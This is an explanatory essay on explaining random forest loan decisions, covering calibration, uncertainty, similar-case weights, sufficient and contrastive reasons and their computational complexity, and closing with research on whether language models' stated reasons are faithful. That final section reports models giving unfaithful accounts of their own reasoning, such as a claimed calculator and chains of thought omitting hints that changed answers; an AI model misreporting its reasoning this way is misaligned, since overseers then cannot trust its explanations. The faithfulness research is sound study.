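This correction multiplies the odds of default by β. In a simulation with β = 0.03, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, compared a forest that tried two features per split with one that tried all ten. Their highest predictions were 0.952 and 0.984 before the correction, and 0.373 and 0.649 after it. On real wildfire records from Alberta, the predicted number of fires varied by more than 40% depending on the settings and the sampling rate. Phelps and colleagues advise against using this formula for tree-based models and recommend learning the correction from data.

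### Checking the numbers against outcomes

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 40% of the applicants given a 40% chance of default do default. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort cases into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of applicants who default. If a bin's average prediction is 40% and 55 of its 100 applicants default, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

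Several studies find that forests do badly on this measure until their scores are corrected. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a forest had an average error of 0.173 over 50 runs. The error fell to 0.034 after isotonic regression, which uses held-out cases to map the forest's scores to observed frequencies without changing their order. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* reports a similar drop, from 0.147 to 0.038, for a forest that interprets muscle signals. Before the correction, a score of 0.65 did not mean a 65% chance of being right. Scores from different forests may not be comparable either. *Machine learning-based tissue of origin classification for cancer of unknown primary diagnostics* uses one forest per cancer type and warns that a score of 0.8 from one forest doesn't correspond to 0.8 from another.

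Lenders have the same problem. Fonseca and Lopes (2017), in *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, tested models on 18 sets of consumer loans for a credit-scoring company. They trained each model on the oldest 60% of the loans, learned the correction from the next 20%, and tested on the most recent 20%. The forests seemed to gain more from one common correction than the other kinds of model did, but it made their predictions worse in about a quarter of cases.

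Shaker and Hüllermeier argue that a forest may not need a separate calibration step if its settings are right. They compared seven calibration methods with three plain forests on 30 public datasets of 130 to 14,980 cases each. The default forest had 100 trees. The tuned forest also had 100, but a search chose its depth, leaf size and other settings. The large forest had 500 trees and no tuning. They split each dataset into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this five times.

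The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The large forest averaged 0.0848, the default forest 0.0856, the tuned forest 0.0881 and the best calibration method 0.0893. On expected calibration error, a calibration method came first and the tuned forest second.

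The tuned forest did worse than the default one almost entirely because of a single dataset of brain recordings, on which tuning cut accuracy from 93% to 72%. Without that dataset, the tuned forest's average would be 0.0843, the best of all. So tuning usually helps, but a lender should check that it hasn't made the model worse.

Their simulations, in which the true probabilities were known, also support this. No calibration method matched the tuned forest, even with as many extra cases to learn from as the forest had for training. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also gives an example in which a forest restricted to limit overfitting was better calibrated. I don't think the earlier studies contradict this.

 

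If a correction greatly improves a forest's results, that particular forest needed fixing, though better settings might also have fixed it. Fonseca and Lopes acknowledge that choosing settings carefully could have improved their results.

Calibration doesn't ensure that a risk estimate is accurate for any individual. If 10% of borrowers default, a lender who gave every applicant a 10% risk of default would be perfectly calibrated, but the number would be useless for deciding between them. A forest could also give 40% to two equally large groups of applicants with true risks of 20% and 60%, which would be calibrated on average but wrong for every applicant.

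### When the trees disagree

A split vote can mean that the outcome is partly a matter of chance, or that the forest has too little data to tell. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, try to separate the two. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds):

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the trees' average probability.
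- Uncertainty from chance is the average of the entropies of the individual trees.
- Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is the total minus the part from chance.

If all 500 trees give the applicant 40%, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and all of it comes from chance. If 200 trees give 100% and 300 give 0%, the average and the total stay the same, but under the formula, all of the uncertainty now comes from lack of knowledge.

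That second forest could be the one with a single borrower in each leaf. Its trees disagree completely, even though the applicant's risk is 40% and more data wouldn't change that. Shaker and Hüllermeier's method reduces this effect by adding two imaginary borrowers to every leaf, one who defaults and one who repays, so a leaf with a lone defaulter gives a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. In the example, this cuts the part of the uncertainty attributed to lack of knowledge from 0.97 bits to 0.08. It is hard to trust an estimate that depends so heavily on one small adjustment.

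Agreement between whole forests can also mislead. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) trained groups of ten forests on the same toy problem, with between 1 and 64 trees in each forest. The more trees each forest had, the less the ten forests disagreed, most noticeably in the gaps between data points, even though the data provided no more information about those gaps.

### How much, but not why

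Even if the lender gets all of this right and the forest's 40% is well calibrated, the applicant learns how risky the forest rates them but not why. The number doesn't show how the missed payment, the debt or the stable income affected the rating.

Trees may cast the same vote based on different features. Of the 200 trees that vote "default", 120 might do so because of the missed payment and the high debt, and the other 80 because of how recently the applicant opened their accounts. Another applicant could get 200 "default" votes entirely because of a low income. The two applicants would need to do different things to get a loan, even though their vote counts are identical.

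The tally also mixes the base rate with the evidence, whereas a weighing of evidence lists them separately. If 40% of a lender's borrowers default, for example, the base rate is the 40% chance of default it would assign to an applicant it knew nothing about.

### Past borrowers as an explanation

Besides a vote count, a forest gives each past borrower a weight. Each leaf frequency is an average over past borrowers, so the average of the leaf frequencies is a weighted average over past borrowers. In a single tree, each borrower who shares the applicant's leaf gets a weight of one divided by the number of borrowers in that leaf, and everyone else gets zero. A borrower's weight in the forest is the average of their weights in the trees.

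Here is a forest of three trees. The applicant's leaves hold two, five and two past borrowers.

| Past borrower | Outcome | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | defaulted | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 40% |
| B | repaid | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0 | 23.3% |
| C | repaid | 0 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 23.3% |
| D | repaid | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 6.7% |
| E | repaid | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 6.7% |

Only A defaulted, so the forest's estimate is A's weight, 40%. Averaging the leaf frequencies (1/2, 1/5 and 1/2) gives the same number.

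Olson and Wyner use a slightly different version, in which a borrower's weight is proportional to the proximity, the fraction of trees where the borrower shares a leaf with the applicant. In the table, A has a proximity of 1, B and C have 2/3, and D and E have 1/3, so A's share of the total is 1/3 and the estimate drops to 33%. This version only approximates the forest, but it lets us treat the forest as kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an outcome by averaging past outcomes, with more weight on similar cases. The function that measures similarity is called the kernel.

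The forest is unusual in that it learns its kernel from the data. In one simulation, Olson and Wyner used 22 features, of which two mattered. Proximity fell steeply when they changed either of those two and barely moved when they changed any of the others. So two borrowers count as similar if they are alike in ways that help predict default, while a shared birthday has little effect.

Olson and Wyner also show that the proximity estimate follows from Bayes' rule if one estimates how typical the applicant is of each group by their average proximity to its members. With a base rate of 10%, an estimate of 40% means that the applicant's average proximity to past defaulters is six times their average proximity to past repayers. The logarithm of this ratio is the total weight of evidence. The forest gives this total but doesn't divide it among the missed payment, the debt and the income.

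### How many borrowers it takes

A list of past cases with exact weights accurately shows where the forest's number came from. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves a similar result for training cases, using only the trees that did not train on the given case. The problem is that the list can be very long. In *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, Boström (2023) found that an average of 5,847 cases had some weight in each prediction by a 500-tree forest that recognized handwritten digits.

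Showing only the cases with the most weight can leave out nearly everything behind a prediction. In the digit forest, the top ten cases carried less than 5% of the total weight. Boström instead changes the model to use only the top cases, so the short list is the whole explanation. With ten cases, accuracy was 97.4%, slightly better than the original forest's 97.2%.

That result may not carry over to loans. Ten images similar to a clearly written 7 will nearly always have the same label, but ten similar borrowers can differ in whether they default. If the lender relied on ten equally weighted borrowers who each had a 40% chance of default, there would be a 38% chance that three or fewer had defaulted. The lender would then estimate the risk at 30% or less and approve an applicant it should have refused. Boström measured how well the shortened forests classified and ranked cases, but not whether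 their probabilities were calibrated, and left testing whether people can use the explanations to later work.

Similar cases have other uses. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) checks how often the forest was right about the applicant's nearest neighbors, which gives a reason to trust or doubt its prediction for the applicant. It also flags people who are unlike anyone in the training data. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) uses proximities to find several kinds of example, including counterfactuals. For a rejected applicant, a counterfactual might be a similar borrower with lower debt whom the lender approved. This is probably the most useful case to show, since it explains why the lender refused the applicant but approved the other borrower.

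Boström suggests that explaining by example works best when the features are hard to interpret but people can look at the examples themselves, as with images. Loan files are closer to the reverse, because "high debt" is easy to understand, while another borrower's file is long and private. Even an applicant who could read the files of their five nearest neighbors would have to guess what those files had in common with their own. A past borrower may share a leaf with the applicant in one tree because both missed a payment, and in another because both have new accounts. The borrower's weight adds these matches together, and separating them requires going back to the tests along each path.

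## Drawing reasons out of an ensemble

A lender can compute reasons for a forest's refusal of an applicant, because it can run the trees on any combination of facts. These reasons identify which facts led to the refusal, which a vote count or a list of similar borrowers doesn't do. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, define several kinds of reason precisely enough for a program to search for them.

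A forest of three trees with one test each is small enough to search by hand. The first tree votes to refuse anyone who missed a payment, the second anyone with high debt, and the third anyone with an unstable income. The applicant missed a payment and has high debt but a stable income, so the trees vote 2 to 1 to refuse.

### Sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons and Shapley values

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's choice, whatever the other features are. For this applicant, the missed payment and the high debt form a sufficient reason, because they secure two of the three votes. The missed payment and the stable income don't form one, because with low debt the vote would be 2 to 1 to approve. The applicant's whole file is always a sufficient reason, but not a helpful one, so researchers look for the smallest one.

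A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change would alter the choice. The missed payment is a contrastive reason by itself, and so is the debt. The income isn't, because an unstable income would only make the vote 3 to 0.

Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could flip the choice while leaving the sufficient reason intact, so the sufficient reason wouldn't guarantee the choice. Here the missed payment and the debt are each contrastive on their own, so any sufficient reason must contain both. Bassan and colleagues use this link in one of their algorithms, which lists the minimal contrastive reasons and then looks for the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each.

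Shapley values give each feature a number. Count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and let v(S) be the forest's average answer when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants in general. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The last bracket is how much feature i moves the average answer once the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average effect over all orders.

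Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have high debt and half have an unstable income, all independently. When the lender knows nothing about an applicant, the forest's average answer is 1/2. If the lender learns only that the applicant missed a payment, the average rises to 3/4, because the forest refuses unless both other trees vote to approve. If the lender learns only that the applicant's income is stable, the average falls to 1/4. The table shows how much each fact changes the average for every order in which the lender could learn the facts.

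| Order in which the lender learns the facts | Missed payment | High debt | Stable income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, debt, income | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Payment, income, debt | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Debt, payment, income | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Debt, income, payment | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Income, payment, debt | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Income, debt, payment | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 |

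The three Shapley values add up to 1/2, which is the rise from the average answer of 1/2 to this applicant's answer of 1.

The sufficient reason shows the applicant what was enough to get them refused. It also lets them predict other cases, since the forest will refuse anyone else who missed a payment and has high debt. The contrastive reasons show what would have got the loan approved. The Shapley values measure how far each fact pushed the forest from its average answer, and only they show that the stable income counted in the applicant's favor.

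People can easily mistake one kind of reason for another. Paying off the debt would get the applicant the loan, but an applicant who sees 1/3 next to "high debt" could think it would only lower the chance of refusal by a third.

Shapley values also depend on who else applies. If only 10% of applicants had missed a payment, 20% had high debt and 20% had an unstable income, the same applicant's values would be about 0.55, 0.46 and −0.07. The missed payment now has the largest value because it is the rarest problem. The forest, the applicant's file, and the sufficient and contrastive reasons are all unchanged. The calculation also treats the features as independent, as do Bassan and colleagues throughout and a popular program for estimating Shapley values. That assumption is doubtful for missed payments and debt, as it was for the weights of evidence.

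### Quick for one tree, hard for a forest

A person can check every case when there are only three features. With 30 yes-or-no features, checking by brute force whether two of them form a sufficient reason means trying more than 268 million combinations of the other 28, so it matters whether a faster method exists. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For an intractable problem, adding one feature can double the time in the worst case.

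Reasons are easier to compute for a single tree than for an ensemble. To check a proposed sufficient reason, a program fixes those features and finds the leaves an applicant could still reach. If those leaves all give the same answer, the reason is sufficient. To find the smallest contrastive reason, the program counts how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite answer, then picks the leaf that needs the fewest changes.

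In a forest, the answer depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, and ten such trees have nearly 100 quadrillion. Many of these are impossible because the trees test some of the same features, and working out which are possible is part of the difficulty.

This table lists the results that Bassan and colleagues prove or collect from earlier work. "Hard" means no algorithm is fast in every case, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

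| Task | One tree | Forest | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | quick | hard | quick | hard |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | quick | hard | quick | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | hard | harder still | quick | harder still |
| Compute Shapley values | quick | hard | hard | hard |

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even in one tree. It is harder in a forest, where a program has to search through many candidate sets and even checking one is hard. The table leaves out neural networks because all four tasks are hard for a single network. Combining several networks makes no fundamental difference, since a program can quickly merge them into one larger network.

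Bassan and colleagues prove that every one of these tasks stays hard even if no tree may exceed a small fixed size, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees' votes. For example, a lender's forest might have 100 trees that each check one short condition, such as "no missed payment, or low debt, or an account older than five years", and vote to approve if it holds, plus 99 trees that always vote to refuse. The forest then approves an applicant only if all 100 conditions hold. To find out whether any change to a file would get it approved, the lender has to work out whether anyone could meet all 100 conditions together, which is a famously hard type of problem.

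The applicant's forest would be easy to understand even with hundreds of trees, because when each tree has one yes-or-no test, the vote is a weighted count of the applicant's good and bad features.

Using fewer trees does make explanations easier to compute. If the number of trees is fixed, a program can go through every combination of leaves in a tractable amount of time, which lets it check sufficient reasons, find the smallest contrastive reason and compute Shapley values. The smallest sufficient reason is still hard to find, but the program can find one from which no feature can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

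I'd be careful with this advice, because ten trees with 1,000 leaves each have 10^30 combinations of leaves, so "few" may have to mean three or four trees. A lender that cuts a forest from 500 trees to three will probably lose much of the accuracy it chose a forest for.

Extracting reasons from an ensemble of linear models can be hard even with only two models. Suppose one model votes to approve applicants with at least 1,000,000 points, the other votes to approve those with at most 1,000,000, and the lender approves only if both agree, so an applicant needs exactly 1,000,000 points. Finding a set of features whose points add up to exactly that total is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so two models with small whole-number weights would probably be manageable. Their proof of the full difficulty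 of finding the smallest sufficient reason needs five linear models.

### Which limits make reasons feasible

In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) work out in more detail which limits on a forest make its choices feasible to explain. Their results for the smallest reasons follow.

| What is limited | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
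|---|---|---|
| Size of each tree | hard | hard |
| Number of trees | hard | feasible for very few trees |
| Number and size of trees | feasible | feasible |
| Number of trees, and leaves with the rarer answer | feasible | feasible |
| Length of the reason | hard | feasible for very short reasons |

The fourth row allows large trees as long as they are lopsided. If a tree has 200 leaves that approve and four that refuse, only the four count towards the limit.

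The last row matters most to applicants. A program can find a short contrastive reason by trying every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on. With 15 yes-or-no features, trying every change to one or two of them takes 120 reruns of the model. This works for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. The number of reruns grows quickly with more features and larger changes, and trying every change to up to three out of 1,000 features takes about 167 million.

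This shortcut doesn't work for sufficient reasons. Even when a proposed reason contains only one feature, the program has to check that no combination of values for the other features could change the choice. A lender may therefore be able to tell an applicant what would have reversed a refusal, even if it can't tell them what guaranteed it.

None of this measures how well people understand a model. Bassan and colleagues use the term "computational interpretability" to distinguish what they measure from human understanding. By their measure, a tree with a million leaves does well on most tasks, even though nobody could read it. Ordyniak and colleagues find that some explanations are harder to compute for a set of if-then rules than for a tree, but a person might well prefer to read the rules.

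These are also worst-case results. They show that no quick algorithm works on every forest, but one may still work on a particular lender's forest.

### Reasons that hold tree by tree

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, tested how hard these searches are in practice. They used 250 cases from each of 15 datasets and limited each search to ten minutes. They found the smallest sufficient reason for only 10 cases, all from one dataset. But on the three datasets they report in detail, their program found, within the limit, sufficient reasons from which no feature could be dropped. That task is also hard in theory, so its worst-case complexity overstated the difficulty here.

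They also propose a weaker kind of reason, called a majoritary reason, that is always quick to find. It is a set of features that guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, each considered separately, and that loses this majority if any feature is dropped. For the applicant, it is again the missed payment and the high debt.

The two kinds of reason differ when different trees can supply the deciding vote. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a three-tree forest that recognizes Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (spreading through new shoots from the side). The forest classifies a plant with all four features as a Cattleya, and fragrance and sympodial growth are sufficient for this. With those two features fixed, the second tree always votes yes, and whenever the first tree votes no, the third votes yes.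 At least two trees therefore always vote yes, but which ones do depends on the other two features. A majoritary reason has to guarantee yes votes from a particular majority of trees, so it needs a third feature, even though the first two already guarantee the forest's answer.

A program can find a majoritary reason as follows:

1. Start with everything in the applicant's file.
2. Remove one feature and check, tree by tree, whether more than half of the trees are still certain to vote for the same answer.
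3. If they are, leave the feature out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had its turn.

This is quick because the program never has to compute how the trees' leaves combine. The result can depend on the order the program tries the features in, so Audemard and colleagues ran it with 50 random orders and kept the shortest reason.

In theory, a majoritary reason can contain arbitrarily many more features than a sufficient one, but in most of the experiments the majoritary reasons were slightly shorter. They were the shortest found in 50 attempts, whereas the program that looked for sufficient reasons did not optimize for length. The smallest majoritary reason is hard to find, but a search that gradually improved its answer produced much shorter reasons within ten seconds.

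The reasons were still long. One forest of 85 trees distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s with 96% accuracy, using 5,000 features that were pixels or combinations of pixels. Its majoritary and sufficient reasons contained roughly 250 to 330 conditions. Another forest, of 25 trees, predicted which students would get a job with 97.6% accuracy. The data had only 13 features per student, but many of the reasons had more than 20 conditions, because the forest splits a number such as an exam score at many points.

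For the students, merging the conditions on each feature easily shortens the list to at most 13 lines, since "score above 60" and "score above 64" together are equivalent to "score above 64". Merging helps less with the digits, and a list of 250 pixel conditions accurately describes the forest but gives a person little idea of why it classified the image as a 4.

### Rules that usually hold

Sufficient reasons may be this long partly because they have to hold for every possible combination of the other features, including patterns of pixels that nobody would ever write. A lender could settle for a reason that nearly always holds among real applicants.

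One way to measure this is to count the combinations of the other features that leave the choice unchanged. In the three-tree forest, the missed payment alone leads to refusal in three of the four combinations of debt and income. Bassan and colleagues show that this count is also quick to compute for one tree but hard for a forest, so in practice a program has to estimate it from a sample or from past cases.

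Rule extraction takes the second route. A typical version works like this:

1. Take the applicant's path through every tree that voted to refuse.
2. Find tests that often appear together on those paths.
3. Add the most promising tests to a rule, one group at a time, as long as they make the rule a better guide to the forest's answers on past cases.
4. Remove any test that turns out to make little difference.

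The lender can then report the rule's precision, which is how often the forest gives the same answer to people who fit the rule, and its coverage, which is the share of people who fit it. Suppose 400 of 10,000 past borrowers missed a payment and had high debt, and a larger forest would refuse 380 of those 400. The rule "missed a payment and has high debt" has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 4%.

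This rule is much easier to read than 250 conditions, but it no longer guarantees a refusal. The forest approves 20 people who fit it, so an applicant who is given the rule as the whole reason for their refusal could rightly ask how those people differ from them. The rule's advantage over explanations fitted from outside the forest is that its tests come from paths the applicant followed, so it can't include a feature that none of the trees used.

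### One tree in place of the forest

The lender could replace the forest with a single tree that makes the same choices, instead of explaining one choice at a time. Such a tree is sometimes called a born-again tree. For the three-tree forest, it looks like this:

| Missed a payment? | High debt? | Unstable income? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | not tested | refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | refuse |
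| Yes | No | No | approve |
| No | Yes | Yes | refuse |
| No | Yes | No | approve |
| No | No | not tested | approve |

The applicant falls in the first row, and their path through this tree is the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal. This is partly luck, since a tree that tested income first would make the same choices but include the applicant's stable income in their path, even though it played no part in the refusal.

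The bigger problem is size. For a forest of 21 one-test trees, each testing a different feature, the smallest single tree that always agrees with the forest has 705,432 leaves. Any one applicant's path has only 11 to 21 tests, so a person might be able to follow it, but nobody could inspect the whole tree. Audemard and colleagues state that no method can translate every forest into a plain list of rules without the list sometimes growing faster than any fixed power of the forest's size. The same limit applies to replacing a forest with one tree, because a program can easily turn a tree into such a list.

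The lender could accept a smaller tree that only approximates the forest. One such tree refuses people who missed a payment and have high debt, and approves everyone else. It has three leaves and does not use income. It agrees with the forest on about 95% of applicants in the population where 10% have missed a payment, 20% have high debt and 20% have an unstable income.

The forest refuses 7.2% of applicants and the small tree refuses 2%, so the tree would have approved 72% of the people the forest refuses. Everyone in that 72% has an unstable income, and income stability is the one feature the tree leaves out. Both models approve most applicants, so their high overall agreement hides how badly the tree matches the forest on refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

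The lender can catch these cases by running both models, although it then has no explanation to offer. Cases where the two models agree for different reasons are harder to notice. Suppose both models approve an applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a stable income. In the small tree, the low debt was enough for approval. The forest also required the stable income, so it would refuse the applicant if they lost their job and applied again.

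### Rudin's objection

Examples like this are behind an objection that the philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and to Babic and colleagues. The objection concerns methods that explain a complicated model by building a second, simpler one. Fleisher puts it roughly like this:

1. The second model works differently from the original.
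2. It also gives different answers in some cases.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So these methods don't provide much understanding.

Babic and colleagues say that such a second model gives people "ersatz understanding", because they think they understand the original model when they don't. A perfect second model wouldn't solve the problem. As Fleisher points out, if it always agreed with the original and people could understand it, the lender could just use it instead.

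Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models in the first place. According to Fleisher, Rudin argues that models such as decision trees and linear regression are about as accurate as neural networks for many purposes, so people don't have to give up accuracy for clarity.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, arguing that science is full of false models that help people understand things. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better. A model of why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still shows how sharing can benefit a bat when others share in return.

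According to Fleisher, such falsehoods, called idealizations, can help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They set some factors to zero to show that those factors make little difference. They can also remove factors that do matter, so that people can see one particular pattern. Fleisher argues that LIME, which fits a simple model around the case in question, does all three. If LIME grays out everything in a photo except the cat's face, a developer learns that the background hardly mattered, even though the network works nothing like LIME's model.

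Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues also saw the similarity to science but took it as a reason to doubt most of these methods, though not explanations that show what would have changed the outcome.

I think Fleisher is right that an explanation doesn't have to be exactly true to be useful. But physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, and they know that it ignores the attraction between real molecules. An applicant who gets an explanation from the lender's small tree that leaves out income can't tell whether income didn't matter or the lender omitted it for simplicity. Income mattered a great deal for 72% of the people the three-tree forest refused.

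Fleisher's own standard for explaining a decision to the person affected is also stricter. Fleisher writes that if a lender tells someone it refused them because their income was too low, that must be what drove the decision. An approximate model could meet this standard in one case and fail it in the next. So the defense works best for developers who want a general picture of a model and can test where the picture fails, and is much weaker for an applicant who gets one explanation of one refusal.

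Rudin's objection also doesn't apply to every explanation produced after the fact. Sufficient, contrastive and majoritary reasons are drawn directly from the forest, without a second model, so any that a program finds are true of the forest. But they can be hundreds of conditions long.

Fleisher and Rudin are closer on the practical question than they seem. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use a simpler model wherever it is about as accurate, and defends approximate explanations for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where many developers believe that simpler models do worse. A lender with 15 familiar features can check whether a simpler model is about as accurate by training a small tree on its past borrowers and comparing the tree's errors with the forest's. If the difference is negligible, the lender has little reason to keep the forest.

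## Reasons that a language model gives in words

A lender could also give the applicant's file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), and it answers by writing one token at a time. Suppose it writes, "We can't approve this loan, because you missed a payment last year and your debt is high." That sentence is easy to follow, unlike a list of 250 pixel conditions from a forest. But the reasons it gives haven't been checked against the network, whereas the program that found the pixel conditions checked them against the forest's trees.

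### Before the answer or after it

A model can write its reasons before or after it answers. Researchers call the step-by-step text that comes before an answer a "chain of thought". Companies now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding the models for good answers.

A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model's earlier text is part of the input for each new token. But the applicant's whole file is also part of the input, and it may already make a refusal likely before the model writes anything. The chain of thought then only has to lead to a refusal, and many different texts could do that.

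Reasons that a model writes after making a choice cannot have affected that choice. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) points out that the model produces these reasons by running again. It predicts text that suits the request to explain, and it does not look up the weights or internal values behind its answer. Sarkar calls such reasons "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are about.

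Sarkar assumes that a language model has no access to its own computation, and concludes that the reasons it gives can't reflect that computation. The assumption seems too strong. While a model writes, it draws on internal values from earlier in the conversation, so it may be able to describe them accurately. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable imitation, whose units often stand for a recognizable idea, and traced which units activated which others. They tested their findings by suppressing the matching patterns in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected.

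When the model adds 36 and 59, it works on the size of the answer and on its last digit side by side:

- For the size, units for "add something near 57" feed into "add something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds into "the sum is near 92".
- For the last digit, units for a number ending in 9 feed into "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which feeds into "the sum ends in 5".

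The rough total of 92 and the last digit of 5 together give 95, which is only 3 away from 92. The next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. Like many people, the model has memorized what 6 and 9 add up to. But it doesn't seem to carry anything, because the rough total already includes the extra ten.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found that the model had used the same units as before.

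The reply is comprehensible and compelling, and its arithmetic is right, but it isn't faithful to how the model got the answer. Someone who believed it would also mispredict the model's mistakes. They might expect 85, which a child gets by forgetting to carry. But if the model picks the number nearest its rough total that has the right last digit, a rough total of 101 would give 105, an unlikely answer from someone who carries.

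Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct. Nothing forced the description to match the method. A lender's model could likewise have learned to give "missed payment and high debt" as its reason from thousands of refusal letters, whatever its decisions actually depend on.

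A model's chain of thought can also differ from its internal calculation. The model wrote out steps that matched its calculation when it was asked for the square root of 0.64. But when it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. Another version of the problem asked for the cosine multiplied by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

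These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what goes on inside the model. Later models may do addition differently. But one clear case is enough to show that a model can give a fluent and correct explanation of a method it didn't use.

### Planting a hint

An easier test does not require looking inside the network. A tester adds a note to the applicant's file that reads "the branch manager thinks we should refuse this one". If the model approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, the note changed the decision. The note is then a contrastive reason, like the missed payment in the three-tree forest, and anyone can check whether the model's stated reasons include it.

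Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing cues to the prompts, such as a statement attributing an answer to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Researchers at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), putting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not necessarily a more complete one. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) still found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often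 than other language models do.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. It then answered them again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer that Young had picked at random. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. For each case, another language model judged whether the chain of thought showed that the first model had relied on the hint. For comparison, Young also used a looser method that searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

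| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the looser method |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

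(Young left out the sixth hint, a change in the order of the options, because it adds no text that a chain of thought could refer to.)

The models' stated reasons mentioned hints least often when the hints involved social pressure, as the branch manager's note does. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear link to model size.

The gap in the professor row comes from different definitions of an acknowledgment. If a chain of thought includes the professor's opinion but then gives other grounds for the same answer, it mentions the hint without stating that the answer relied on it. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows that the scoring method can reverse the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the looser method and seventh under the judge.

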